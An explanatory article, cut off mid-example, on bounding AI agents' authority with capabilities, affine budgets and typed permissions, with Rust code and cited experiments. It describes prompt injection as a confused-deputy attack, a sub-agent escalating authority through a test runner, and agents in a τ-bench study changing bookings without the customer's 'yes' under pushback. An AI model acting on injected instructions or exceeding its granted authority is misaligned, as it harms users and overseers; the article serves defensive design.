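# Capability-based authority for AI agents: affine capabilities, scoped delegation and expiry

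## What a capability is and why AI agents need bounded authority

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable value that names a resource and permits certain actions on it. A program can read a file only if it holds a capability to do so, even if it knows the file's name and location. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, liken a capability to a ticket because presenting it proves the right to access the object it names. Designers of time-sharing computers developed the idea in the 1960s to keep different users' programs from interfering with one another on the same machine. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out on files, accounts and networks.

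Someone who gives an agent a task wants it to have enough authority to finish, with a limit that holds even when the model selects a bad action. Whether capabilities can provide that limit depends on what each part of the agent does.

### The parts of an agent, and which of them acts

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop. The harness describes the available tools in the model's input, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. When the model's output contains a structured call to one of these tools, the harness parses the call, executes it and adds the result to the input for the next round. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the same cycle and emphasizes how many parties it involves, which may all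 be separate: the user who asks for something, the model that picks the call, the runtime that holds the credentials (passwords, access tokens or the user account under which the process runs), and the service that receives the request.

The harness, or a tool server it contacts, opens files on the model's behalf. Because the harness is ordinary code, it can be written to block a request. The enforcement point is where software checks a requested action and can still block it. Surapani and colleagues want an enforcement point at every tool call, whereas many systems rely on a broad credential issued at the start.

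An orchestrator, the agent that receives the task, can start sub-agents, which are further model loops that handle parts of the work, each perhaps with its own instructions, memory and credentials. There are also many tools for these agents to use. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools act on the world as well as read from it.

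An instruction to the model, such as "edit only files under src", cannot replace a check because it is just more text in the model's input. Surapani and colleagues cite studies in which an attacker's text, also in the model's input, changed whether an application called outside services or disclosed data.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most programs run with ambient authority rather than capabilities. Ambient authority is the power a program has because it runs as a given user or process, so naming a resource is enough to act on it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the Unix function `open()` as an example. The caller passes a file name without choosing a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who the caller is.

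*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, compares two Unix commands that do the same job but need different amounts of authority, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. In the `cp` version, the shell passes two strings, and `cp` has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any two names, `cp` needs the power to open every file the user can open. In the `cat` version, the shell opens both files first and gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are small numbers that stand for the open files. `cat` needs no other authority to do the job, although on a real Unix machine it still runs with all of the user's authority. A harness whose file-writing tool accepts an arbitrary path is in the same position as `cp`, with a language model supplying the names.

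Ambient authority also causes trouble when a program works for more than one party. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler kept statistics on language use in a file in its home directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to write optional debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed it to write to BILL, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

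None of the obvious repairs works well. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but some users have legitimate access there, and nobody had thought of the name SYSX when the code was written. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare tried a new system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. By then the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen boolean operators.

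Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It should have used its license to write statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output. A program in this position is a deputy, and a deputy is confused when someone manipulates it into using one party's authority for another party's purpose.

Capabilities solve this problem. The compiler holds a capability to the statistics file. The user gives it the program to compile and a capability to the destination for the debugging output, which the compiler uses to write that output. A user who holds no capability to BILL can't pass one to the compiler. Because a capability both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, the operating system doesn't have to guess whose authority applies.

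AI agents are deputies too. An agent that reads a user's inbox has the user's authority while taking in text from anyone who can send an email. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection, planting instructions in content a model will read, as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions from outside text.

The analogy is limited because Hardy's compiler followed fixed code and always wrote each kind of output to its proper destination; only the permission check went wrong. A model that has read a malicious email may choose the wrong capability from those it properly holds, even when the capabilities are kept separate. Separation limits the damage to what those capabilities allow, which is a weaker result than Hardy got for his compiler. Even in conventional software, capabilities cannot prevent every attack, according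 to a proof from work on confused-deputy attacks that Koepe (2019) reports in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*.

### Capabilities and access control lists

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, at MIT, described a supervisor program built on capabilities in 1966, more than twenty years before Hardy published the same remedy. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, treats theirs as the original capability model. The textbook *Capability-Based Computer Systems* explains how such systems work. Each running program has a list of capabilities, and each entry contains an identifier for one object and a set of access rights. To write to a file, the program gives the position of an entry on its list. The system looks up the entry, finds the object and checks whether the rights include writing. The program can move entries around and pass them on, but it cannot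 alter their bits directly, which would let it forge access to anything.

The usual alternative is the access control list. For each object, the operating system keeps a list of the users who may use it and how. A program can try to name any object, and the system checks that object's list. In a capability system, a program cannot even form a request for an object that is missing from the program's own list.

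An access control list and a capability list can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each user, a column for each object, and the permitted actions in each cell, a column is an access control list and a row is a capability list. Textbooks often present the two as equivalent views of this table, which Miller and colleagues call the "Equivalence Myth". They object that the table is a snapshot. It omits how programs refer to objects, who gets a row, and how the cells may change, and the two kinds of system differ on all three.

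For agents, the most important question is probably what counts as a subject. An access control list has to name its subjects, so administrators prefer ones that rarely change, which in practice are user accounts. Every process under one account then looks alike. Miller and colleagues, writing in 2003, knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. If a harness starts and stops sub-agents by the minute under one developer's account, the file system cannot distinguish a sub-agent that should only run tests from one that should edit code. An engineer can give each sub-agent its own account, but then somebody has to keep editing the lists, and the right to change one entry on an object's list generally brings the right to change all of them. A holder of capabilities, by contrast, manages its own list and can pass on a single entry.

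### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two old design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper describe what a bound on an agent's authority should achieve. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object.

It is hard to give an AI agent only the privileges its job needs, because those privileges depend on the plan the model picks, and the user usually grants authority before it picks one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to write a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or upload them to a hosted service. Either plan produces the report, but uploading discloses the records to another company, and permission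 to read a record does not include permission to transmit it. A finished report therefore doesn't show that the assistant stayed within its grant.

Complete mediation is difficult for a different reason. One tool call can trigger effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call does not cover those effects. Zhou and Zhang also warn against treating a list of the tools a model can invoke as a grant of permission to invoke them, which is a separate decision.

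### Permission and authority

Least privilege is ambiguous because "privilege" can mean either permission or authority. Miller defines permission as what a program may do directly with the access it holds, and authority as everything it can cause to happen, directly or through others.

Agent A has no permission to write to the file `deploy.yaml`, but agent B does. A is allowed to send messages to B, and B writes whatever A asks for into the file. A can therefore put any text it likes there, so it has authority over the file without permission to write to it. Checking A's permissions alone could miss this. A's authority depends on its permission to message B, B's permission to write to the file, and B's habit of complying, and it disappears if any of these is removed. B can also limit A's authority by complying only with certain requests. If B accepts only changes to a version number, A can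 change only version numbers in the file, even though no permissions have changed.

Miller turns this into a set of bounds. Let $CP$ be the current permissions, $EP$ the permissions that programs will in fact end up with, and $EA$ the authority that they will end up with. $EP$ and $EA$ depend on what the programs do, and nobody can compute them in general. One can, however, compute larger sets that are sure to contain them. The topology-based bounds $TP$ and $TA$ use only the graph of who can reach whom, and assume the worst of everyone in it. The behaviour-based bounds $BP$ and $BA$ also use what is known about how some of the programs behave. Then

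$$CP \subseteq EP \subseteq BP \subseteq TP, \qquad EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA, \qquad EP \subseteq EA.$$

The permission sets, even the broad $TP$, can't show whether A can ever affect `deploy.yaml`, because A may get its text into the file without ever gaining permission. $TA$ is safe, but relying on it rules out many harmless arrangements, including the one where B accepts only version numbers. $BA$ is the useful set, provided that somebody actually knows how B behaves.

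With agents, the analysis depends mostly on that proviso. If B is a language model, its compliance or refusal is only a tendency, so a cautious analysis must fall back on $TA$ and assume that B will do anything its permissions allow. If B is a short program that parses a version number and rejects everything else, $BA$ applies. This is a good reason to put small pieces of ordinary code on the paths between agents.

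An object can also have permission without authority. Using the formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), Koepe describes an object that holds a reference to another but whose only method does nothing. By these definitions, someone has authority over an object if a call can alter it. That suits a study of program state but is too narrow for agents, because an agent can copy out a password without altering anything.

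Miller says it is unclear whether "least privilege" should mean least permission or least authority. It has to mean least authority for anyone worried about what an agent might do, but permissions are easier for software to check.

### A worked case: repairing failing tests

An invented case makes the distinction concrete. A developer asks an orchestrator to repair the failing tests of a Python project. The orchestrator works with two sub-agents: a runner, which runs the tests and reports what fails, and a patcher, which edits the source code. For this task the orchestrator holds:

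- read on `project/**`, meaning every file at any depth below the project directory;
- write on `src/**`, the project's source code;
- execute for `pytest`, which runs the tests, and `mypy`, which checks type annotations;
- 20 dollars of model spending;
- one hour.

Read, write and execute are capability classes, the kinds of action a capability permits. The patterns and program names define each capability's scope, the set of resources and arguments it applies to. Together, the five entries form the ceiling, the most authority any agent may receive within the task.

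A plain record of rights is not enough to enforce a budget, because it can be copied. If the orchestrator could give each sub-agent a copy of the budget and keep the original, a 20-dollar task could cost 60 dollars. Making the budget an affine value prevents this, because a program can use an affine value at most once and cannot copy it.

Now suppose that the orchestrator gives the runner read and execute permission and the patcher read and write permission, so that neither can both change code and run it. `pytest` still loads and executes the project's code. The patcher can write a line into `src` that deletes the developer's home directory, and the next time the runner starts the tests, that line runs with the permissions of the `pytest` process. If the process runs under the developer's account without a sandbox, those permissions cover every file the developer can touch. The patcher has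 permission to write only below `src`, but its authority comes close to the developer's own because the runner, doing its job correctly, executes what the patcher writes. A check on the patcher's tool calls would not prevent this, since each call is permitted.

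## Capabilities that cannot be copied: affine and linear values

No part of the program must be able to copy the 20-dollar budget in the repair task, but most values can be copied. A program that holds the number 20, a file path or a password can pass it to three functions and still have it afterwards. Before a program runs, the compiler's type checker works out what type of value each expression produces and rejects the program if the types don't fit. It can also forbid copying for chosen types of value. This technique comes from logic and needs only a few rules.

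### Contraction and weakening

Logicians write $\Gamma \vdash B$ when the conclusion $B$ follows from a list of assumptions $\Gamma$. Designers of type systems borrow the notation. For them $\Gamma$, the context, lists the variables that a piece of code may use, and $\Gamma \vdash e : \tau$ means that in this context the expression $e$ has type $\tau$. Ordinary logic is relaxed about how often a proof uses its assumptions. Harvard's *Substructural Type Systems* (2022), a set of lecture notes, traces this to explicit rules, two of which matter here. Slightly simplified, they are:

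$$\text{contraction:}\ \ \frac{\Gamma, A, A \vdash B}{\Gamma, A \vdash B} \qquad\qquad \text{weakening:}\ \ \frac{\Gamma \vdash B}{\Gamma, A \vdash B}$$

In each rule, what is above the line justifies what is below it. Contraction means that if $B$ follows from two copies of $A$, it also follows from one, because a proof may use $A$ twice. Weakening means that if $B$ follows without $A$, it still follows when $A$ is added, because a proof may leave $A$ unused.

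Both rules are harmless for facts, but not for things that get used up. Wadler points out in *A taste of linear logic* that you can use a proven theorem as often as you like, but you can eat a cake only once. An approval, like the cake, should be usable only once. If $A$ is one approval to deploy and $B$ is a pair of deployments that each need their own approval, contraction lets a program carry out both deployments with a single approval.

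An affine type system drops contraction but keeps weakening, so a program can use each variable at most once. A linear type system drops both rules, so a program must use each variable exactly once. Practical languages apply these restrictions only to selected types, so that programs can still reuse ordinary values such as integers.

To enforce the restriction, the checker has to divide the context. Take a function expression $e_1$ applied to an argument $e_2$. Both parts run, so they must not both use the same approval. The rule for application is

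$$\frac{\Gamma_1 \vdash e_1 : \tau \to \tau' \qquad \Gamma_2 \vdash e_2 : \tau}{\Gamma_1 \circ \Gamma_2 \vdash e_1\, e_2 : \tau'}$$

where $\Gamma_1 \circ \Gamma_2$ is a context that the checker has split in two. Each restricted variable goes to exactly one side, and ordinary variables go to both. Pairs follow the same rule. Suppose that the context contains an approval `a` and the code is the pair `(deploy a, deploy a)`. The checker can send `a` to the left half or to the right half. Either way the other half mentions a variable that its context lacks, and the program fails to type-check.

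The checker splits the context between the condition and the branches, and gives both branches the same share because only one of them runs. It therefore accepts `if tests_pass then deploy a else archive a`, even though `a` appears twice. Counting how often `a` appears in the text would wrongly reject such programs.

When the checker for a linear system reaches a single variable or a constant, it also requires that no restricted variable is left over in the context, because no subterms remain that could use it. An affine system omits this requirement, so a program can leave a value unused. *An affine-intuitionistic system of types and effects* (2010) proves that, in a language with side effects, adding unused assumptions to a well-typed program leaves it well typed, even though the application rule sends each affine assumption to either the function or the argument, but not both.

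If a program could put an approval inside an ordinary record and copy the record, it would have two approvals. The Harvard notes rule this out by forbidding unrestricted pairs and functions from containing restricted values. In a harness, it's natural to put everything a sub-agent needs into one configuration record and give each sub-agent a copy. If the record contains an approval, the program can't copy the record.

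### An approval that one deployment uses up

Rust, a systems programming language that Mozilla developed, brings affine values into everyday code. Each value has one owner. Assigning the value to another variable or passing it to a function moves ownership, and the old name becomes unusable. Harvard's *Substructural Type Systems* (2025), the slides for a later run of the same course, describes affine types as a model of these move semantics. Simple types such as integers opt out, and a programmer can make other types copyable by giving them the traits `Copy` or `Clone`. (A trait in Rust is a set of operations that a type supports.)

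Suppose that the developer wants to approve the release of the repaired project, and that one approval should permit one deployment.

```rust
pub struct Approval { commit: String }   // neither Copy nor Clone

pub fn deploy(approval: Approval) {
    println!("deploying {}", approval.commit);
}

fn release(approval: Approval) {
    deploy(approval);
    deploy(approval);   // error E0382: use of moved value: `approval`
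}
```

The second call fails to compile because the first call moved the approval into `deploy`, so `release` can't pass it again. Because the field `commit` is private, code outside the module can't construct an `Approval`. It can only use one that the module has created, presumably after a person pressed a button.

An affine approval is single-use only if every function that acts on it takes ownership of it. Rust also lets a function borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without taking ownership. If `deploy` took `approval: &Approval`, where the ampersand marks a borrowed reference, `release` could call `deploy(&approval)` repeatedly and the compiler would accept it. Any number of read-only references to a value can exist at once. Rust allows only one reference that can change the value at a time, but the owner can lend out another as soon as the first one ends. A reviewer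 should first check the signatures of the functions that act on the approval, since one ampersand there is enough to make it reusable.

Agents add a complication, because the compiler checks the harness and not the model. The model decides while the program is running how many times to request a deployment. If the harness calls `deploy(approval)` inside its loop, the compiler rejects the program, because the second time around the loop the approval would already be gone. The programmer has to write something like this:

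```rust
let mut slot = Some(approval);
while let Some(call) = next_deploy_call() {
    match slot.take() {
        Some(approval) => deploy(approval),
        None => refuse(call),
    }
}
```

Here `slot` either contains an approval or is empty, and `take` removes whatever is in it. On the model's first request, `take` returns the approval. On the second, the slot is empty and the harness refuses the request. This check happens at run time, but the type checker ensures that the programmer handles the empty case. It can't stop a restarted process from loading the same approval from disk again. Preventing that requires a record outside the program.

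Software can also treat an approval as a state of the conversation. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this by offering the model only the tools that are legal at the current step. Sikaroudi tested it on 50 airline tasks from $\tau$-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers in which agents must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The customers pushed back the first time, with words to the effect of "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent changed bookings without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. The Concordat agent never did, and its success rate on the tasks did not differ significantly from the standard agent's. However, the same test for the word "yes" both opens the tools and scores the result, as Sikaroudi acknowledges. The Concordat agent's lack of violations is therefore weaker evidence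 than it seems, and the main finding is how often the standard agent acted without a "yes".

A state lasts longer than a single-use value, though. In the airline protocol, a "yes" makes every booking-changing tool available at least until the customer's next message, so one "yes" can cover several changes. The word test would also accept "yes, but not that one", an example Sikaroudi gives. An approval that named one change and disappeared when the harness made that change would be stricter about both how many changes are allowed and which ones. In Python this would have to be a run-time check too, since the language has no affine types.

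### Dividing a budget

A budget is an amount, so a single-use rule is not enough to limit spending. Requiring that no sub-agent get a bigger budget than the orchestrator does not limit the total either. Suppose the orchestrator in the repair task has 20 dollars and adds a third sub-agent, a reviewer, to the runner and the patcher. Each of the three can have a cap of 20 dollars, so the task can again cost 60, even though nobody has copied a budget. In general, if the orchestrator has $B$ and each of $n$ sub-agents has a cap $b_i \le B$, the total can reach $nB$. If each of the three sub-agents then starts three more under the same rule, those nine can spend another 180 dollars.

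Read permission doesn't behave like this. Three agents with permission to read the project can read exactly the same files as one. Spending uses a budget up, so what has to stay within the limit is the sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \le B$$

Caps of 8, 7 and 5 dollars satisfy this but leave nothing for the orchestrator. It also makes model calls, so in practice it would have to keep a share.

Some type systems build this addition into contraction. *A unification of graded and substructural logics* (2026) gives the general form:

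$$\Box_{m+n}\,T \multimap (\Box_m T) \otimes (\Box_n T) \qquad\qquad \Box_0\,T \multimap I$$

The type $\Box_n T$ stands for a value of type $T$ that a program may use in quantity $n$, $\multimap$ marks a function that uses up its argument, and $\otimes$ marks a pair. The left-hand formula lets a program split one value into two that share the original quantity. A budget of 20 can thus become an 8 and a 12, and the 12 can become a 7 and a 5. The right-hand formula lets a program discard a value with quantity zero, where $I$ is the type of an empty result. The type checker does the arithmetic, so the quantities must be part of the types. This works well for a program whose costs are known in advance, but poorly for model calls, because their price depends on how much text the model produces.

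A Rust programmer can instead keep the amount as a plain number inside an affine value. Ownership then guarantees that there is only one current balance.

```rust
pub struct Refused;
pub struct Budget { cents: u64 }   // neither Copy nor Clone

impl Budget {
    pub fn spend(self, amount: u64) -> Result<Budget, Refused> {
        let left = self.cents.checked_sub(amount).ok_or(Refused)?;
        Ok(Budget { cents: left })
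    }
    pub fn split(self, amount: u64) -> Result<(Budget, Budget), Refused> {
        let left = self.cents.checked_sub(amount).ok_or(Refused)?;
        Ok((Budget { cents: amount }, Budget { cents: left }))
    }
}

fn orchestrate(budget: Budget) -> Result<(), Refused> {
    let (runner, rest) = budget.split(800)?;      // 8 dollars; 12 left
    let (patcher, reviewer) = rest.split(700)?;   // 7 dollars; 5 left
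    start(runner, patcher, reviewer);
    budget.spend(100)?;   // error E0382: use of moved value: `budget`
    Ok(())
}
```

Both `spend` and `split` take `self` without an ampersand, so they take ownership of the old budget and return new ones. The call to `budget.spend` near the end fails to compile because `split` has already taken ownership of the original 20-dollar budget.

The subtraction in `split` ensures that 8, 7 and 5 make 20 when the program runs, and the compiler doesn't check this. `split` uses `checked_sub`, which reports failure if the result would be negative. Without the subtraction, the program would still compile, but every split would create money. Ownership stops other code from bypassing the arithmetic by using an old balance, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the arithmetic itself.

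Concordat had such a mistake. Its budgets cover tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), tool calls and dollars. When an agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Sikaroudi reports that version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 20 dollars could give a sub-agent −5 dollars and be left with 20 − (−5) = 25. The two budgets still add up to 20, so a test comparing the total before and after would have passed, even though the first agent could now spend 25 dollars. Version 0.0.4 accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. The Rust example prevents this error by using the type `u64`, which has no negative numbers.

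### The Token Budgets experiments

Agents overspend in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. One user reported about 2,150 dollars of unintended spending. Another spent 235 dollars in four days because of a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Khan adds 47 entries that record missing features and requests, for a total of 110. Delegation caused the problem in 11 of the 110 entries, typically because several sub-agents spent from the same allowance at once. Retry loops caused it in 27, and in 12 the framework had no working budget.

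A second person classified the entries independently, and the two agreed well on which were confirmed incidents (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on the mechanism behind each one (a kappa of 0.44), so the counts of 11, 27 and 12 are rough. The catalogue shows that overspending recurs in unrelated projects, but Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often a typical agent overspends.

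Khan then built a 1,180-line Rust library around an affine `Budget` type much like the one above. It adds a `merge` operation that combines two budgets, so a sub-agent can return what it didn't spend. Before each model call, the library estimates the call's maximum price and subtracts that amount from the budget. If the budget can't cover it, the library refuses the call without sending anything to the provider. After a completed call, it refunds the difference between the estimate and the reported charge. Khan also wrote nine small programs that break the rules, for instance by cloning a budget or spending it twice, and the compiler rejected all nine.

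In the most telling experiment, which concerns delegation, three sub-agents run at the same time under one cap, and each makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call costs 23 thousandths of a cent, so the three together cost 69, which is over the cap of 60. The unguarded version uses asyncio, Python's library for concurrent tasks. Each sub-agent checks that enough money remains, waits for the model's answer, and then records the cost. While the first is waiting, the second and third check against the same total, which hasn't been updated yet, so all three calls go ahead.

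That version overshot the cap in 30 of 30 runs. Khan's summary sets it against three disciplined alternatives, which overshot in 0 of 30 runs each. The detailed results contain a fourth, with the same outcome:

| Implementation | Cap | Calls made | Spent per run | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locked counter | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
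| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, one budget behind a lock (shorter prompt) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A correctly locked Python counter kept spending under the cap as well as the affine type did. A lock lets only one task at a time run a piece of code, so each sub-agent can check the balance and reserve its money in a single step. With a cap of 60, the Python version completed one call and the Rust version completed none. The Rust version divided the budget in advance and gave each sub-agent 20, which was less than the 31 that the library had to reserve for a call.

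The run with a cap of 100 provides little evidence about safety, because the unguarded code would also have spent only 69. It does show that the split version lets work through when there is enough money. Khan set the model's temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from its output, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. The 30 out of 30 result therefore demonstrates how the race happens, as Khan also stresses, but should not be read as a statistical result.

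In Rust, the faulty version does not compile. Khan translated the race into Rust in three ways: giving two sub-agents the same budget, cloning the budget, and using the parent budget after a split. The compiler rejected all three. In Python, the safe and unsafe versions look alike, and the programmer has to remember to add the lock. Rust's compiler check seems a real but narrow advantage in a large code base. A Rust programmer who keeps the tally in an ordinary shared integer can recreate the race, and the last row of the table depends on careful locking just as the Python version does. With a single agent there is no race to prevent, and a four-line Python counter matched the library there too.

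It's also easy to read too much into the phrase "typed budget". The cap in dollars is run-time arithmetic. Let $r_i$ be the amount that the library reserves for call $i$, $c_i$ what the provider charges for it, and $B_0$ the initial budget. Leaving refunds aside, the claim is

$$\sum_i c_i \;\le\; \sum_i r_i \;\le\; B_0.$$

Subtraction enforces the inequality on the right, and ownership prevents the rest of the program from bypassing the subtraction. The inequality on the left depends on the outside world. It holds if the estimate is high enough, the provider respects the limit on output length, and prices stay the same during the session. With refunds, the provider must also report its charges truthfully.

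Providers sometimes report usage incorrectly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. When the provider reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138 percent on average. The program can't detect underreporting from its own ledger, which contains only what the provider reported. Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to 23 percent.

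So far, the estimates have been good enough to keep the library within its cap in all 160 live runs at different temperatures, which are more independent of one another. But the library is cautious. By default it reserves four to six times what a call ends up costing, so when the budget is tight it will reject calls that would have fit.

The guarantee does not cover reasoning models, which produce hidden text before the visible answer. The provider bills for this text. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the visible volume and treats it as not bounded by the ordinary output limit, so the left-hand inequality fails. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit, with the library as a second layer. This is a large gap because many of the models people now choose for agents are reasoning models.

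None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, and most are in Python, but Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, with an adapter of about 40 lines. Four sub-agents running at once spent 4.00 cents under a cap of 5 cents. Each reserved money from a shared pool for one call at a time, which avoids leaving money unused in small shares assigned to each agent. With a shared pool, run-time code enforces the total, and the affine type prevents each reservation from being spent twice.

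### Dropped authority and dropped duties

Rust allows a program to drop a value without using it. This is nearly always fine for values that represent authority, since the task may fail but the agent stays within its limits. A sub-agent that loses its budget halfway through can only spend too little, and an unused approval doesn't deploy anything. The `Budget` code above relies on this. If a program asks `spend` for more than the remaining balance, the function returns `Refused` and the whole balance is lost. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, and a better version would return the budget along with the error.

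Khan chose affine over linear types because programs often stop early on an unrelated error, and a linear type would force the programmer to dispose of the leftover budget explicitly at each of those points. An agent that finishes under budget shouldn't cause a type error either.

Affine types do not enforce duties, because weakening lets a program leave a value unused. Suppose the runner gets a value that represents the exclusive right to use the test database. If it hits an error and drops that value without handing the database back, the other agents may wait forever. An agent that must report what it changed can also do harm by failing to report. Affine types allow both omissions, whereas a linear type makes the compiler reject any path through the code on which the program fails to hand back the database or file the report. The Harvard notes give open files as the standard case, where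 a program must close each file exactly once.

A single action can involve both affine and linear values. A `deploy` function could take an affine approval, which its holder may leave unused, and return a linear "report due" value, which the caller must pass to the function that writes the log. *Linear Types for Agent Safety*, a blog post by Björn Roberg and Anthropic's model Claude, proposes a linear value of this kind for file access: every write returns a proof that the program must give to the audit log. The idea is sound within the harness. The post also claims that an agent with a typed budget "mathematically cannot" exceed it. Khan's experiments show that this goes too far, because types can protect the ledger but can't control what the provider bills.

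Linear types only partly guarantee that a program performs a duty. The compiler checks that some permitted function used up the value, so a `file_report` function with an empty body would pass. A program can also crash or loop forever before it reports. If a language model writes the report, the type doesn't ensure that the text is true.

Rust can handle part of this without linear types. A type can have a destructor, code that runs automatically when its owner goes out of scope. Rust closes files this way, which works because closing a file requires no decision. A destructor is a poor place to report what the agent did, since it takes no arguments and can't return an error. Haskell's main compiler, GHC, goes further by supporting functions that must use their argument exactly once. *Linear types*, the GHC manual page, still labels the feature experimental and warns users to expect bugs.

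The choice between affine and linear depends on what the value represents. Move is a language for programs that handle digital assets on a blockchain, and its verifier rejects code that copies or drops an asset. Khan regards this as a stronger guarantee than Rust's, but one that requires a special virtual machine. It is the right guarantee for Move because dropping a coin would destroy someone's property. An agent's budget is only permission to spend money, which stays in the account until a provider charges for it, so no money is lost if the budget is dropped.

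Other designers have applied the restriction to capabilities themselves. In Austral, a systems language with linear types, a program starts with one root capability, derives narrower ones from it (for access to the file system, for example), and must explicitly dispose of each. Some proposals for capability hardware include "linear capabilities". When a program moves one of these between registers, the processor clears the original register, so even machine code that was never type-checked cannot copy the capability. Despite the name, these capabilities are affine in the sense used here, because a program can still lose one by overwriting its register.

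## Capabilities in the type system: classes of action and tracked references

An affine budget limits how much of a resource an agent can use, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of action from another. In the repair task, the runner may read files and run the tests, while the patcher may read files and write to some of them. A harness can record these permissions in a table and check it at each call. It can also give each capability class its own type, so that code that uses a read capability to write doesn't compile.

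### One type for each class

In Rust, the types could look like this:

```rust
pub struct Read;
pub struct Write;

pub struct Cap<C> {
    root: PathBuf,           // private field
    class: PhantomData<C>,   // records the class; takes up no memory
}

pub fn read_file(cap: &Cap<Read>, path: &str) -> io::Result<String> { /* ... */ }
pub fn write_file(cap: &Cap<Write>, path: &str, text: &str) -> io::Result<()> { /* ... */ }

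fn run_tests(cap: &Cap<Read>) {
    let _ = read_file(cap, "tests/test_parser.py");
    let _ = write_file(cap, "src/parser.py", "");   // error E0308: mismatched types
}
```

`Cap<C>` is a single definition with a type parameter `C`, which the programmer sets to a class of action. `Cap<Read>` and `Cap<Write>` contain the same data, a root directory, but the compiler treats them as different types. The signature of `write_file` requires a `Cap<Write>`, and `run_tests` has only a `Cap<Read>`, so the last call fails to compile. The functions borrow the capability because an agent that may read a file once can usually read it again.

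The private field matters as much as the parameter because, as with `Approval`, it stops code outside the module from constructing the value. Programmers call this a private constructor, and it makes the capability unforgeable within the program. A reviewer can then learn a lot from signatures alone. For example, a function that takes only a `Cap<Read>` can't call `write_file` unless it gets a write capability from somewhere else, such as a global variable.

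The compiler can't check the path because the model picks it while the program is running, so `read_file(cap, "../../.ssh/id_rsa")` passes the type checker like any other call with a string. `read_file` has to resolve the path and check that the result is below `root`. Similarly, a function that makes network requests has to check the host at run time.

Rust code can also bypass the whole scheme by calling the standard library's `std::fs::write`, which takes a path and some text and needs no capability. Any function in the harness can call it with the full ambient authority of the process. Class types in Rust therefore catch mistakes by programmers who use the module, but they don't confine code whose author wants to bypass the module.

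Tool calls add another difficulty, because a model produces only text and can't pass a `Cap<Write>` to anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) represents the class of action as ordinary data instead of a type. In CapScope, the paper's harness for coding agents, a capability is a record with an effect (`read`, `write` or `exec`) and a scope, and the harness checks each tool call against the calling agent's records. This handles any call a model can produce, but the compiler can't detect a code path that skips the check.

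A language can have unforgeable values without static types. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a language for agent programs whose variables have no fixed types. A program that needs an outside service requests access and gets an opaque handle. The virtual machine that runs the program blocks any attempt to convert the handle to a string, save it or print it, so the password or token behind it never reaches the model.

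### How capture checking works

If the model writes its actions as short programs instead of structured tool calls, a compiler can check them directly, and the harness runs a program only if it passes the type checker. Because the model is then an untrusted programmer, the language must not give it access to anything like `std::fs::write`, and the types must record which capabilities a piece of code can use as well as which arguments it takes.

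Scala 3 has an experimental feature for this, capture checking. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built an agent harness on it. (Martin Odersky is Scala's designer.)

In most typed languages, a function that takes a string and returns nothing has the same type whether it ignores the string or writes it to disk. Capture checking adds a capture set to the type, which lists the capabilities that the value may hold. If `f` is a capability for a file, the function

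```scala
(s: String) => f.write(s)
```

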